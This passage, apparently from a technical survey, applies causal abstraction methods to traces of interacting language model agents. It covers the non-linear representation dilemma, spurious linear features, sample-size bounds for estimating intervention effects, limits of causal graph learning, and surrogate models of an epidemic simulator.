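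An example with two votes shows how mixing does harm. Suppose one encoding stores agent 1's vote and agent 2's vote, and another stores whether they disagree and agent 2's vote. Both contain the same information. In the second encoding, though, agent 1's vote has no block of its own, so setting it to "no" means recording a disagreement if agent 2 votes yes, and none otherwise. The intervention now depends on agent 2's vote, whereas in the first encoding it simply sets a fixed value.

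In a synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference encoder and ten others. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data accurately enough to use. Interventions carried over from the reference encoder to those four with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012.

This theorem needs no runs because it takes the blocks and an exact abstraction as given. Zaghw and colleagues do not show how to learn either from data. The theorem also assumes deterministic models, while agents normally sample their words. It is still relevant to preparing traces. Encoding each agent's messages separately keeps the blocks apart from the start. A single vector for the whole transcript may mix them, so a researcher who edits a few coordinates to change the reviewer's position may also change the other agents' positions.

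## When an abstraction fits but explains nothing

Analysts who use a language model to turn messages into group-level variables usually adjust its prompt until the high-level model fits. Suppose the hypothesis is that a team's morale after the first round determines whether the coordinator accepts a proposal, and the language model reads the first round and labels morale high or low. If the coordinator's opening comment tends to reveal its verdict, the best-fitting prompt may be one that makes the language model label morale high whenever that comment sounds favourable. The labels then predict the decisions well, even in new runs, but raising the team's morale would not change the decisions.

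Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an extreme version of this problem can occur in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the mapping between the two levels can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any neural network that solves the task. The theorem concerns neural networks, not groups of agents, and only part of the argument applies to traces.

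### The theorem

Here the low-level model is a neural network whose variables are the activations of its neurons. The high-level model is an algorithm, a small deterministic causal model that reaches the answer through named intermediate steps. In one task, hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the first two objects match and whether the last two match, then compares the results.

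Interchange interventions test whether a network implements the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a source and a base. They copy the part of the internal state that supposedly stores "the first pair matches" from the source run into the base run, let the base run finish, and make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Because a network may spread one variable over many neurons, the researcher first recodes each layer with a reversible function, the alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates, then apply the inverse map to get activations the network can continue from.

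The theorem says that some alignment map makes this accuracy 100% if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
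- The network solves the task.

To build the map, Sutter and colleagues choose coordinates so that each one alone identifies the whole activation, and therefore the input. This is possible because there are only countably many activations to label and uncountably many real numbers to use as labels. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source input and the others identify the base input. No normal run produces this combination, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation. The mixed coordinates contain enough information to work out the algorithm's answer, so Sutter and colleagues choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that one exists. Because networks are continuous, uncountably many nearby activations give the same answer, which leaves enough unused ones to keep the map reversible.

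Suppose the base input is two squares followed by a circle and a star, so the correct answer is no. In the source input, the first pair doesn't match. After the swap, neither pair matches in the algorithm, so it answers yes. The map decodes both inputs from the mixed coordinates and gives the network an activation that leads to yes. The network never has to compare the objects in a pair, because the map determines the answer itself, like a lookup table with an entry for every possible swap.

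### What the experiments found

A map can exist and still be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could train linear and non-linear maps. The linear maps were essentially rotations of the activations, and the non-linear maps were reversible neural networks. For hierarchical equality, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved the task more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the natural algorithm fit much worse in the third layer, and a researcher might conclude that the network no longer stored the two comparisons there in a usable form. With non-linear maps, the fit was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

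Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known answer. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for whether each of three pairs matches. The formulas "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)" and "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)" always agree, but they use different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a network to use the steps of the first formula. In the second layer, linear maps gave the first formula a perfect score and the second about 75%, while non-linear maps gave them almost equal scores. When the researchers trained a network on the second formula instead, linear maps gave the first formula about 65%, and non-linear maps gave both formulas perfect scores. The extra flexibility of the non-linear maps therefore hid a distinction that the linear maps had correctly found.

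They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. A typical input introduces Juana and Kristi, says that Kristi gave something away, and asks the model to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person introduced. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so the problem is in this respect worse than the theorem implies. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete.

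The flexible maps failed on one algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores the first object and does the rest in a single step. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too, but its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the non-linear map could not get above 55% even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it got above 99% on them, apparently by memorising them.

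### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

The high scores above come from held-out test sets, so overfitting to the training data does not explain them. Sutter and colleagues note that their learned maps generalise to unseen inputs, and leave open why they do.

One of their follow-up experiments suggests part of the answer. In the main test on the Pythia models, the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps fitted fairly well. So the spurious fit probably depended on particular names, which the random split of sentences had left in both the training and test sets.

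The morale labels would also fit the held-out runs in a random split, because the coordinator's opening comment reveals the verdict in those runs too. A held-out set can expose a spurious abstraction only if it differs from the other runs in whatever the fit depends on, and the analyst may not know what that is.

### What carries over to agent traces

The encoding half of the argument carries over easily. Two long runs almost never contain the same text, so a flexible encoder could in principle encode the identity of the whole run in a single variable labelled "cohesion". In practice, the encoder is more likely to pick up an early sign of the outcome, as with morale, or the outcome itself if it has the full transcript.

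The other half of the proof relies on the inverse map, which chooses the activation that the network receives after a swap. Ordinary logs have no counterpart to this map, because nobody writes anything back into the group. Experiments with fixed wording have none either. If the experimenter overwrites agent 1's vote with "yes", the actual coordinator reads that word and decides. The encoder cannot change the decision, and if a program records the decision directly, the encoder cannot relabel it either. A high-level model that predicts the wrong acceptance rate then fails. This is the main reason not to take the theorem to mean that every abstraction of a group of agents is trivial.

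The protection disappears if a language model writes the replacement text and the analyst can choose among its attempts. Suppose "set morale to low" means rewriting the first round in a gloomier tone, and the analyst keeps the rewrites that lead to the predicted rejection. Some of these will mention a fatal flaw in the proposal. For almost any verdict, some text would persuade the coordinator to give it, much as each answer in the theorem has an activation that leads to it.

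Even then, the proof doesn't transfer directly. It needs uncountably many activations to keep the map reversible, but there are only countably many texts. It also assumes a deterministic network, whereas agents normally sample their words. If the coordinator accepts a given set of messages half the time, no encoding of those messages can predict its individual decisions better than chance. But the consistency condition only requires the high-level model to match probabilities, so randomness doesn't rule out models that fit but explain nothing.

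When the set of interventions is small, an analyst can construct a trivial fit without a theorem. An analyst who tests twelve interventions can define one high-level variable with a value for each intervention and record the corresponding acceptance rates. With enough runs, this model predicts the acceptance rate correctly for all twelve but makes no prediction for a thirteenth. The resulting table doesn't explain the group's behaviour, but a flexible encoder can learn an equivalent table that is easier to mistake for an explanation.

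### Replies to the triviality problem

The most direct remedy is to limit the class of mappings. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly, and say to decide this case by case. We have no comparable hypothesis about how the text of traces encodes the state of a group. An analyst can still choose a narrow class, such as vote counts, or ratings by a fixed language model with a fixed rubric.

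In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) allow only constructive abstractions, in which each high-level variable is computed from its own separate cluster of low-level variables. For traces, this rule would stop an encoder from using the coordinator's comment to compute the team's morale if the comment already belongs to another variable. The encoder could still compute morale from the remaining messages with a function of any complexity, and those messages may quote the coordinator. Méloux and colleagues also intervene on the variables that the mapping leaves out, to check that they have no influence. In their tests on ten simulated systems with known explanations, only causal measures that included this check reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones.

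Simple mappings can be spurious too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. But a linear map can define a coordinate that combines this neuron with the direction that makes the model write "are" instead of "is". Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes the verb from singular to plural, as if gender controlled it. They prove that such a linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group, and that a rotation is enough under stricter assumptions.

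They found a realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates seemed to locate a variable for carrying the one, and swapping it had the predicted effect on held-out sums. But deleting those two dimensions only reduced the model's accuracy to 98.8%, so ordinary addition hardly seems to depend on them. (The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.)

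The same thing could happen in a study of agents that swaps polite messages for rude ones. If the polite messages also happen to endorse the proposal and the rude ones criticise it, politeness will appear to control the verdict. Researchers could test this by rewriting the messages from ordinary runs in a neutral tone, keeping their content, and checking whether the verdicts change. This would be the equivalent of deleting the two dimensions.

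Another reply is to report how accuracy rises with the complexity of the mapping. Interpretability researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say that debate never reached a solution. In their results, the score of linear maps followed the language model's performance during training much more closely than that of non-linear maps. That makes the linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers admit they cannot justify this intuition formally.

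An analyst could compare three ways of measuring the high-level variables from traces: word counts, a linear classifier on text embeddings, and a language model with a tuned prompt. If the high-level model fits only with the tuned prompt, the fit is suspect but not necessarily spurious, because it may take a capable reader to recognise sarcasm or a veiled threat. The complexity of these methods is also hard to measure, since a prompt as short as "Rate the team's morale" invokes a function with billions of parameters.

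Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. They connect the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition of computing, physical systems would trivially implement computations. They reply that even a complicated mapping provides real control, since anyone who has it can set a high-level variable and get the predicted result. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

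Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child compares the two relations, the same ability should work for arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell them apart. If it doesn't, the child has learned something narrower, such as a lookup table for shapes and faces that has no entries for arrows.

This seems the right way to divide the question. A developer who only wants to choose among twelve tested prompts needs no theory, just the table of their acceptance rates. But the table can't predict the acceptance rate of an untested prompt, and that prediction is usually the reason for wanting a causal model of the group. Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the mappings in the theorem were strikingly hard to learn. They were hard to learn for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not for the randomly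 initialised language models.

### Three checks for traces

**The analyst should fix the mapping before seeing the results.** This means writing down the variables, the encoder and its prompt, the messages each variable may use, the outcome measure and the intervention mapping, then applying them unchanged to fresh runs. The encoder should see nothing from after the moment its variable describes. This procedure guards against labels adjusted after the fact, outcomes that leak into the variables, and interventions reinterpreted once the results are in. It doesn't guard against a mapping that was wrong from the start. For example, the count of yes votes is a simple group variable, but it still fails if the coordinator defers to agent 1. The statistical analysis should also account for any search over many prompts before the mapping was fixed.

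An abstraction should be tested on kinds of intervention that were not used to fit it. In the three-agent vote, suppose the model is fitted to runs in which agent 1 casts the only yes vote. It predicts acceptance with probability 0.9, and new runs of the same kind will keep confirming this. If agent 2 casts the only yes vote instead, the model still predicts 0.9, but the actual probability is 0.3, an error of 0.6. More demanding tests would change the order of speakers, add an agent, or replace one agent's language model. The analyst has to specify beforehand which high-level intervention each of these changes corresponds to. Otherwise, the intervention mapping can be chosen afterwards to hide the error.

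This check catches lookup tables and fits that depend on particular names or phrases. A model that fails may still be valid for a narrower set of interventions. Passing does not show that the model holds for interventions that differ from all those tested. If every replacement message has the same flaw, such as politeness that always comes with an endorsement, a new kind of intervention that reuses those messages will have that flaw too.

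For groups of agents, the counterpart of the randomly initialised network is a group whose members cannot influence each other. The analyst can create one by running the agents again without delivering their messages to each other, or by delivering messages from unrelated runs on the same task, which keeps the contexts similar in length and style. The analyst can also avoid new runs by assembling artificial groups from existing logs, taking each agent from a different run. The encoder, the tuning procedure and the search for a high-level model must be the same as for the real groups. If "mutual influence" explains these groups as well as the real ones, the good fit is not evidence of influence.

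Scrambling must preserve the agents' common causes, so the analyst has to know what they are. In the earlier example of the shared briefing, agent 2 votes yes in 82% of the runs in which agent 1 does. If the analyst pairs agents from runs chosen at random, the figure falls to 50%, and the original 82% looks like influence. The figure stays at 82% if the analyst pairs only agents that received the same briefing, which correctly shows that the pattern doesn't require interaction. An abstraction can also fit artificial groups badly merely because their members reply to remarks that nobody in the group made.

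If a high-level model fits a real group better than a scrambled version of it, that is evidence only that the agents interact. The model may still describe the interaction wrongly, and the analyst may have misnamed its variables. Some correct abstractions should fit both versions equally well. If agents vote independently and a program accepts the majority's choice, the vote count is an exact abstraction, and scrambling the agents will not worsen its fit.

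## How many runs an estimate needs

Too few runs alone can make a comparison between a real group and a scrambled one misleading. Even if an effect is identifiable, an estimate of it from 100 runs can be badly wrong.

### Estimating one probability

Suppose an experimenter overwrites one agent's message with the same text in $n$ independent runs and records how often the group accepts a proposal. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of independent observations that lie between 0 and 1. The average misses the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to have

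$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the acceptance probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 2,950. The usual normal approximation gives a figure of only about 385 runs, even in the worst case, where the true probability is 0.5, but it is less reliable in small samples. Some statistics are even harder to estimate. Estimates of entropy, for example, are biased as well as noisy.

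*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the same formula to abstractions of neural networks. Each test draws an input and an intervention from stated distributions and scores the disagreement between the network and the high-level model from 0 to 1. The formula bounds the error in the average score. Scoring single runs suits a deterministic network but not agents that sample their words, because even a perfect high-level model that predicts a probability of 0.5 gets a disagreement score of 0.5 in every run. Researchers studying agents have to repeat each intervention or use a score that allows for this randomness.

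Much smaller samples sometimes work. Méloux and colleagues report that their measure of abstraction error can converge with as few as 30 sampled interventions. For arbitrary scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of only 0.25 with 30 samples, so the scores in their simulated systems presumably vary little. They built the mappings by hand, and their measure compares the two models under the same noise, which users of a hosted language model usually cannot control.

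### What a summary saves

Suppose ten agents vote yes or no, and a coordinator reads the votes and decides. The votes have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint settings, so estimating the acceptance probability for each setting takes about 756,000 runs. If only the number of yes votes matters, there are 11 values, and about 8,100 runs are enough. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, replacing 100 individual votes with their total reduces about $10^{30}$ settings to 101.

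These figures allow each estimate a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.05. To be 95% confident that all the estimates are within 0.05, a study needs about 2.2 million runs for the joint settings and 13,400 for the count.

The saving is available only to someone who can set the votes. If ten agents vote independently and each says yes half the time, a unanimous no occurs on average once in 1,024 runs. Collecting 738 examples of it from ordinary logs therefore takes about 756,000 runs, as many as an experiment needs to cover every combination of votes.

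The saving also depends on the agents being interchangeable, which takes more runs to test. An exhaustive test would require all 1,024 settings. A test that needs fewer runs fixes the count at five, chooses the five yes-voters at random in each run, and compares the acceptance rate when a given agent is among them with the rate when it is not. About 1,480 runs are enough to estimate both rates to within 0.05 for any one agent, and the same runs can be used for the other nine. This test would detect a coordinator that strongly defers to agent 1, but not one that is more lenient whenever agents 1 and 2 cast the same vote, because that preference raises both rates equally for every agent.

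### Why messages are not independent samples

Counting messages instead of runs makes a dataset look much larger than it is. Messages in the same run share a task, a briefing and a history, so they tend to resemble each other. If any two messages in a run have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ runs of $m$ messages carry as much information about an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

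independent messages. With 100 runs of 50 messages and a correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 messages are worth about 463. For a rate of 50%, an analyst who treated them as independent would report a margin of 1.4 percentage points, when the correct margin is 4.6. Longer runs hardly help. However many messages the 100 runs contain, they are never worth more than $1/\rho = 5$ each, or 500 in total.

Neighbouring messages are usually more alike than distant ones, so using a single correlation for all pairs of messages is a simplification. An analyst can avoid this simplification by computing one number per run and treating the runs as the sample.

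Runs can also depend on each other. If 1,000 runs cover 20 tasks, with 50 runs per task and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes on the same task, they give about as much information for predicting outcomes on new tasks as 93 independent runs. A public platform is the extreme case, since it amounts to a single run.

Changes of model version limit how far back an analyst can pool runs. If a team produces 200 runs a month with a model that its provider updates every month, one month of runs gives a margin of about 0.10. Pooling four months reduces the margin to just below 0.05, but if the acceptance rates under the four versions were 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the pooled estimate would be close to 0.55, which is not the rate of any version. The next version may have yet another rate.

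### Checking results along the way

The figure of 738 runs holds only if the experimenter fixes it in advance. An experimenter who checks after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible sample sizes, giving less to later ones, and takes about 4,170 runs to get within 0.05. Committing to five checks and dividing the risk equally among them takes about 1,060.

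Asiaee also uses a method based on betting. For each possible value of the average error, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any value against which the gambler does reach 20. It rules out wrong values sooner when scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments on image classifiers and the small language model GPT-2, betting reduced the number of runs needed to certify a result by a factor of 10 to 30.

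Researchers also like to run more tests where an abstraction has already failed, such as cases in which agent 1 casts the only yes vote. A plain average would then overestimate the error over the original distribution of interventions. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to oversampled interventions. If half of the tests follow the original distribution, no weight exceeds 2. But the simple interval becomes twice as wide, so reaching the same margin takes at least four times as many runs.

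### Choosing among many abstractions

Searching for the abstraction in the same data further increases the number of runs needed. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten agents into groups, from ten groups of one to one group of ten. Each grouping corresponds to a possible high-level model whose variables are the numbers of yes votes in the groups. Suppose the experimenter sets all ten votes at random in every run, and each grouping comes with a finished model that predicts acceptance or rejection. Then the experimenter can use every run to score every grouping, with 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

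The chance that at least one of $K$ estimates misses is at most the sum of their separate chances of missing. This is the union bound. To keep the total below $\delta$, each estimate may have a risk of only $\delta/K$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the 115,975 groupings, this comes to about 3,070 runs. The best-scoring grouping is then at most 0.1 worse than the truly best one. If each grouping needed its own runs, the total would be about 86 million even without the correction.

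| Candidates | Number | Runs to get every error within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One abstraction, fixed in advance | 1 | 738 |
| Groupings of ten agents | 115,975 | 3,070 |
| Groupings of twenty agents | $5.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 7,050 |
| 50-word prompts from a 10,000-word vocabulary | $10^{200}$ | 92,800 |

The number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with $K$. The last row is for an analyst who uses a language model to turn messages into variables and can tune its prompt. The bound must then cover every prompt the search could have reached, not just the ones the analyst tried.

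Computing time grows much faster. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) describes an algorithm that scores every candidate. Its running time is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of interventions. At a million scores per second, scoring each grouping of twenty agents once would take more than a year and a half.

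Reporting the best fit without correcting for the number of groupings tried can make a grouping seem predictive when none is. If the coordinator ignores the votes and tosses a coin, every grouping has a true error of 0.5. After 100 runs, the best of the 115,975 groupings will have an error of about 0.28 if their scores vary independently. In practice the bias would be smaller, because similar groupings make similar predictions. The 95% interval for a single abstraction is $0.28 \pm 0.14$, which excludes 0.5, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that one division of the agents into factions predicts 72% of the decisions. The union bound widens the margin to 0.28, and the interval then includes 0.5.

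Using separate runs to choose the abstraction and to measure its error usually takes fewer runs than using the same runs for both. Measuring the chosen abstraction's error takes only 738 fresh runs, no matter how many candidates the analyst has tried, provided nobody uses those runs to choose again.

### Effects that are identifiable but hard to estimate

Hoeffding's inequality works well when each run directly measures the quantity being estimated, as in an experiment. Estimating an effect from ordinary logs can take far more data. In *PAC-Causal Learnability*, Wei, Jha and Page (2026) call an effect learnable if some finite number of samples is enough to estimate it to a given accuracy and confidence in every model the assumptions allow. Identifiability requires only that models with different effects generate different data. That difference can be arbitrarily small, so an identifiable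 effect may not be learnable.

Their example uses an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. For agents, the instrument could be a random choice between two briefings for agent 1. Suppose the briefing affects the group's decision only by changing how confident agent 1 sounds. In a linear model, dividing the briefing's effect on the decision by its effect on confidence gives the effect of confidence on the decision, even if hidden causes affect both. This works whenever the briefing has some effect on confidence, so the effect of confidence on the decision is identifiable. But if the briefing changes confidence only slightly, models in which confidence has very different effects generate almost identical logs. The effect is therefore not learnable, because no single sample size is enough for every non-zero strength of the instrument. If that strength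 has a known minimum $\lambda$, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon^2)$, so a briefing half as effective needs four times as many runs.

Wei and colleagues' general bound on the number of runs depends on identification strength, target complexity and nuisance complexity. Identification strength measures how much the data must differ when two effects differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Target complexity is higher, for example, for a separate effect for each type of task than for one average effect. Nuisance complexity reflects how hard it is to estimate the other quantities needed, such as the probability that a reviewer objects to a given kind of code. Wei and colleagues prove that every method needs more runs when identification is weak, but leave open whether the same is true when target or nuisance complexity is high.

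Rare behaviour is one cause of weak identification. If $\alpha$ is the smallest probability of the rarer action on any task, the minimum number of samples grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$. A reviewer that objects in 1% of runs requires about 25 times as many samples as one that objects in half of them. Randomising the reviewer's instructions may therefore improve the estimate more than collecting ten times as many logs. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so they are better for comparing designs than for choosing an exact number of runs. They also assume independent samples, which for groups of agents are runs, not messages.

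### Learning the graph from finite data

Many methods for learning a causal graph test whether two variables are independent once a third is held fixed. For example, two agents' votes may be independent once the analyst knows the briefing they shared. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no general test can do this when the third variable is continuous. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however much data it uses. That is no better than reporting dependence at random. A continuous score for the briefing's persuasiveness has endless decimal places, and both votes might depend on the distant ones in a way that no finite sample can rule out.

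The theorem does not apply if the third variable has only a few values, as a vote count does, because the analyst can run a separate test for each value. It does apply if the variable is a text embedding. Raw text is discrete, but if no context occurs more than once, the analyst has no observations with the same context to compare.

Shah and Peters recommend predicting each of the two variables from the third and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. This test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough, which the analyst has to judge for each application.

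They also mention that testing is possible when the distribution of one variable given the third is known. An analyst who can rerun an agent's model on a logged context can estimate this distribution directly by drawing as many alternative replies as the query budget allows. This requires the full context, not a group-level summary of it.

Graph-learning methods usually also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because effects cancel out. For example, stricter instructions might make a reviewer object more, which lowers acceptance, but also make the programmers write better code, which raises it. If the two effects are equally strong, the instructions and the acceptance rate will look unrelated. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) discusses the most common defence of the assumption,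 that exact cancellation has probability zero. But with a limited sample, a near-cancellation can also make the variables look unrelated.

Near-cancellations are common. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, generated random linear systems and looked for correlations that should be non-zero but fell below a threshold. In systems of ten variables, each connected to two others on average, they found at least one in nearly every system at a threshold of 0.1, in about 90% at 0.01 and in about 70% at 0.001. The smallest correlation a sample can detect shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so these thresholds correspond very loosely to a hundred, ten thousand and a million runs. Making every direct effect large helped in sparse graphs but not in dense ones, where many paths can cancel, and a discussion in which every agent reads every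 message has a dense graph.

Agent traces record the order of messages. In the three-variable example of Uhler and colleagues, knowing the order removes the faithfulness problem, so the analyst only has to test whether each direct effect is zero. An analyst who reduces a run to a few overall averages loses this advantage.

Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found similar limits for non-linear systems. They generated 90 datasets from five-variable systems and scored every possible graph, using the same kind of neural network that had generated the data, so a poor search or an unsuitable model is unlikely to have caused the errors. The method found the right graph, up to Markov equivalence, for 26 of the 90 datasets with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. Even with 8,000 samples, almost a quarter of the edges were wrong on average. Message logs should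 be easier because they record order, which the observations in these tests lacked.

### Guarantees for learned abstractions

No finite-sample guarantee appears to exist for abstractions learned from interacting language model agents. Guarantees do exist for learned causal models of other systems. For example, *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022) bounds the number of samples needed to learn the causal structure shared by several discrete environments, but it does not cover learning a smaller model of a group.

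The closest result is in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026). An abstraction fitted under one noise distribution may fail under another, so their method looks for the value mapping with the smallest worst-case error over all noise distributions within a chosen radius of the observed one. They measure the radius by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

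They prove how large the radius must be to contain the true noise distribution with high probability, assuming that samples are independent and extreme values are rare. With $d > 2$ low-level variables, this radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Halving it therefore takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 8 times for three variables and 1,024 times for ten agents described by one number each. For a text embedding with 768 coordinates, the factor has 232 digits.

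Another of their theorems limits the worst-case error of the learned mapping within the radius. Together, the two theorems come close to a finite-sample guarantee for a learned abstraction, but only if the value mapping is linear and the researcher already knows both causal graphs, the interventions and the intervention mapping. If the researcher must estimate the functions linking the variables, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

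In their experiments, robustness helped much more on images of coloured digits than on battery-coating measurements. On the battery measurements, with noise added to all the test data, the radius from the theorem gave an average error of 297, against 320 with a radius of zero, which is a small difference given standard deviations of around 150. On the images, the error was 215 with the theorem's radius and about 22,200 with a radius of zero. A smaller radius, chosen because it performed best, reduced the error on the images to 48, so the theorem's radius can be far from ideal. An update to an agent's model would be a harder test, because it changes both the noise and how the agent responds to its context.

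Even an imperfect abstraction can save runs if its error is known. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use a coarse simulator that needs little computation to discard poor actions before testing the rest in a simulator that needs much more. Zennaro and colleagues had proved that the average rewards of an action and its high-level counterpart differ by at most the sum of the abstraction error and the distortion that the value mapping introduces into the reward. Dyer and colleagues keep every action whose counterpart has an average reward within twice this sum of the best counterpart's. In a simulated epidemic, where they had to choose which community to lock down, a small enough margin led to better decisions overall than testing every action in the more demanding simulator.

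The same approach could help a developer choose among forty prompts for a group of agents. If the high-level model's error is at most 0.05 and the mapping leaves the reward unchanged, the developer can discard any prompt whose predicted success rate is more than 0.1 below the best. Extra runs of the high-level model cannot reduce this margin, because it comes from the abstraction, not sampling. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that the error may be unknown. Measuring it to within 0.05 for each of the forty prompts would take about 29,500 runs of the actual group. The developer could use those runs to choose the best prompt without any abstraction.

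## Tests on simulators whose mechanism is known

Researchers can run any intervention on a simulator and compare the result with what a learned abstraction predicts. The simulators they have used for this contain no language models. Their agents follow short rules for catching a disease, hunting prey or voting on pollution, and the output is already numerical, so researchers don't have to turn text into variables first. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on traces of language model agents.

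### Learning a faster version of an epidemic

In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) aim to replace a slow simulator with a surrogate, a faster high-level model that responds to interventions in the same way. Their epidemic simulator places one person in each cell of a square grid. At each step, a susceptible person has a fixed chance of catching the disease from each infected neighbour, an infected person has a fixed chance of recovering, and a recovered person has a fixed chance of becoming susceptible again. A lockdown sets the chance of infection to zero for five steps and then restores it.

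The researchers chose by hand a value mapping that counts the susceptible, infected and recovered people at each step. They learned the surrogate and the intervention mapping together. A lockdown that starts at step 7 in the simulator always corresponds to one that starts at step 7 in the surrogate, but a neural network translates the three probabilities. Some translation is necessary because people on the grid infect only their neighbours, whereas the standard epidemic equations assume everybody mixes with everybody.

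They compared three surrogates. The first consists of the standard equations and learns only the translation of the probabilities. The second is a recurrent neural network, which reads the probabilities step by step and carries a memory forward. The third is a hybrid, in which a recurrent network corrects the output of the equations. All three produce a probability distribution over the counts at each step.

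In the notation used for the consistency condition, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \eta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big)\,\Big\|\,P_H^{do(\omega(i))}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the distribution from which the researchers draw interventions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the surrogate gives less probability to outcomes that the simulator produces. Nobody can write down the simulator's distribution, but it doesn't depend on the surrogate. Minimising the loss therefore means maximising the average log-probability that the surrogate gives to simulated outcomes, which the researchers can estimate from samples alone.

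Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate on two different sets of 1,000 simulated runs. Both sets varied the three probabilities and the share of people infected at the start, but only one included lockdowns. They call the surrogates trained without lockdowns "observational", but admit in a footnote that this is a misnomer because they set the probabilities themselves in both cases. The comparison is therefore between training that includes the intervention of interest and training only on other interventions. Ordinary logs would usually contain less variation than either set.

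The table gives the mean squared error on 1,000 new runs, as the median of five training repeats.

| Surrogate | New runs include lockdowns: trained with lockdowns | New runs include lockdowns: trained without | New runs have no lockdowns: trained with lockdowns | New runs have no lockdowns: trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 0.82 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent network | 0.35 | 4.94 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
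| Hybrid | 0.34 | 1.85 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

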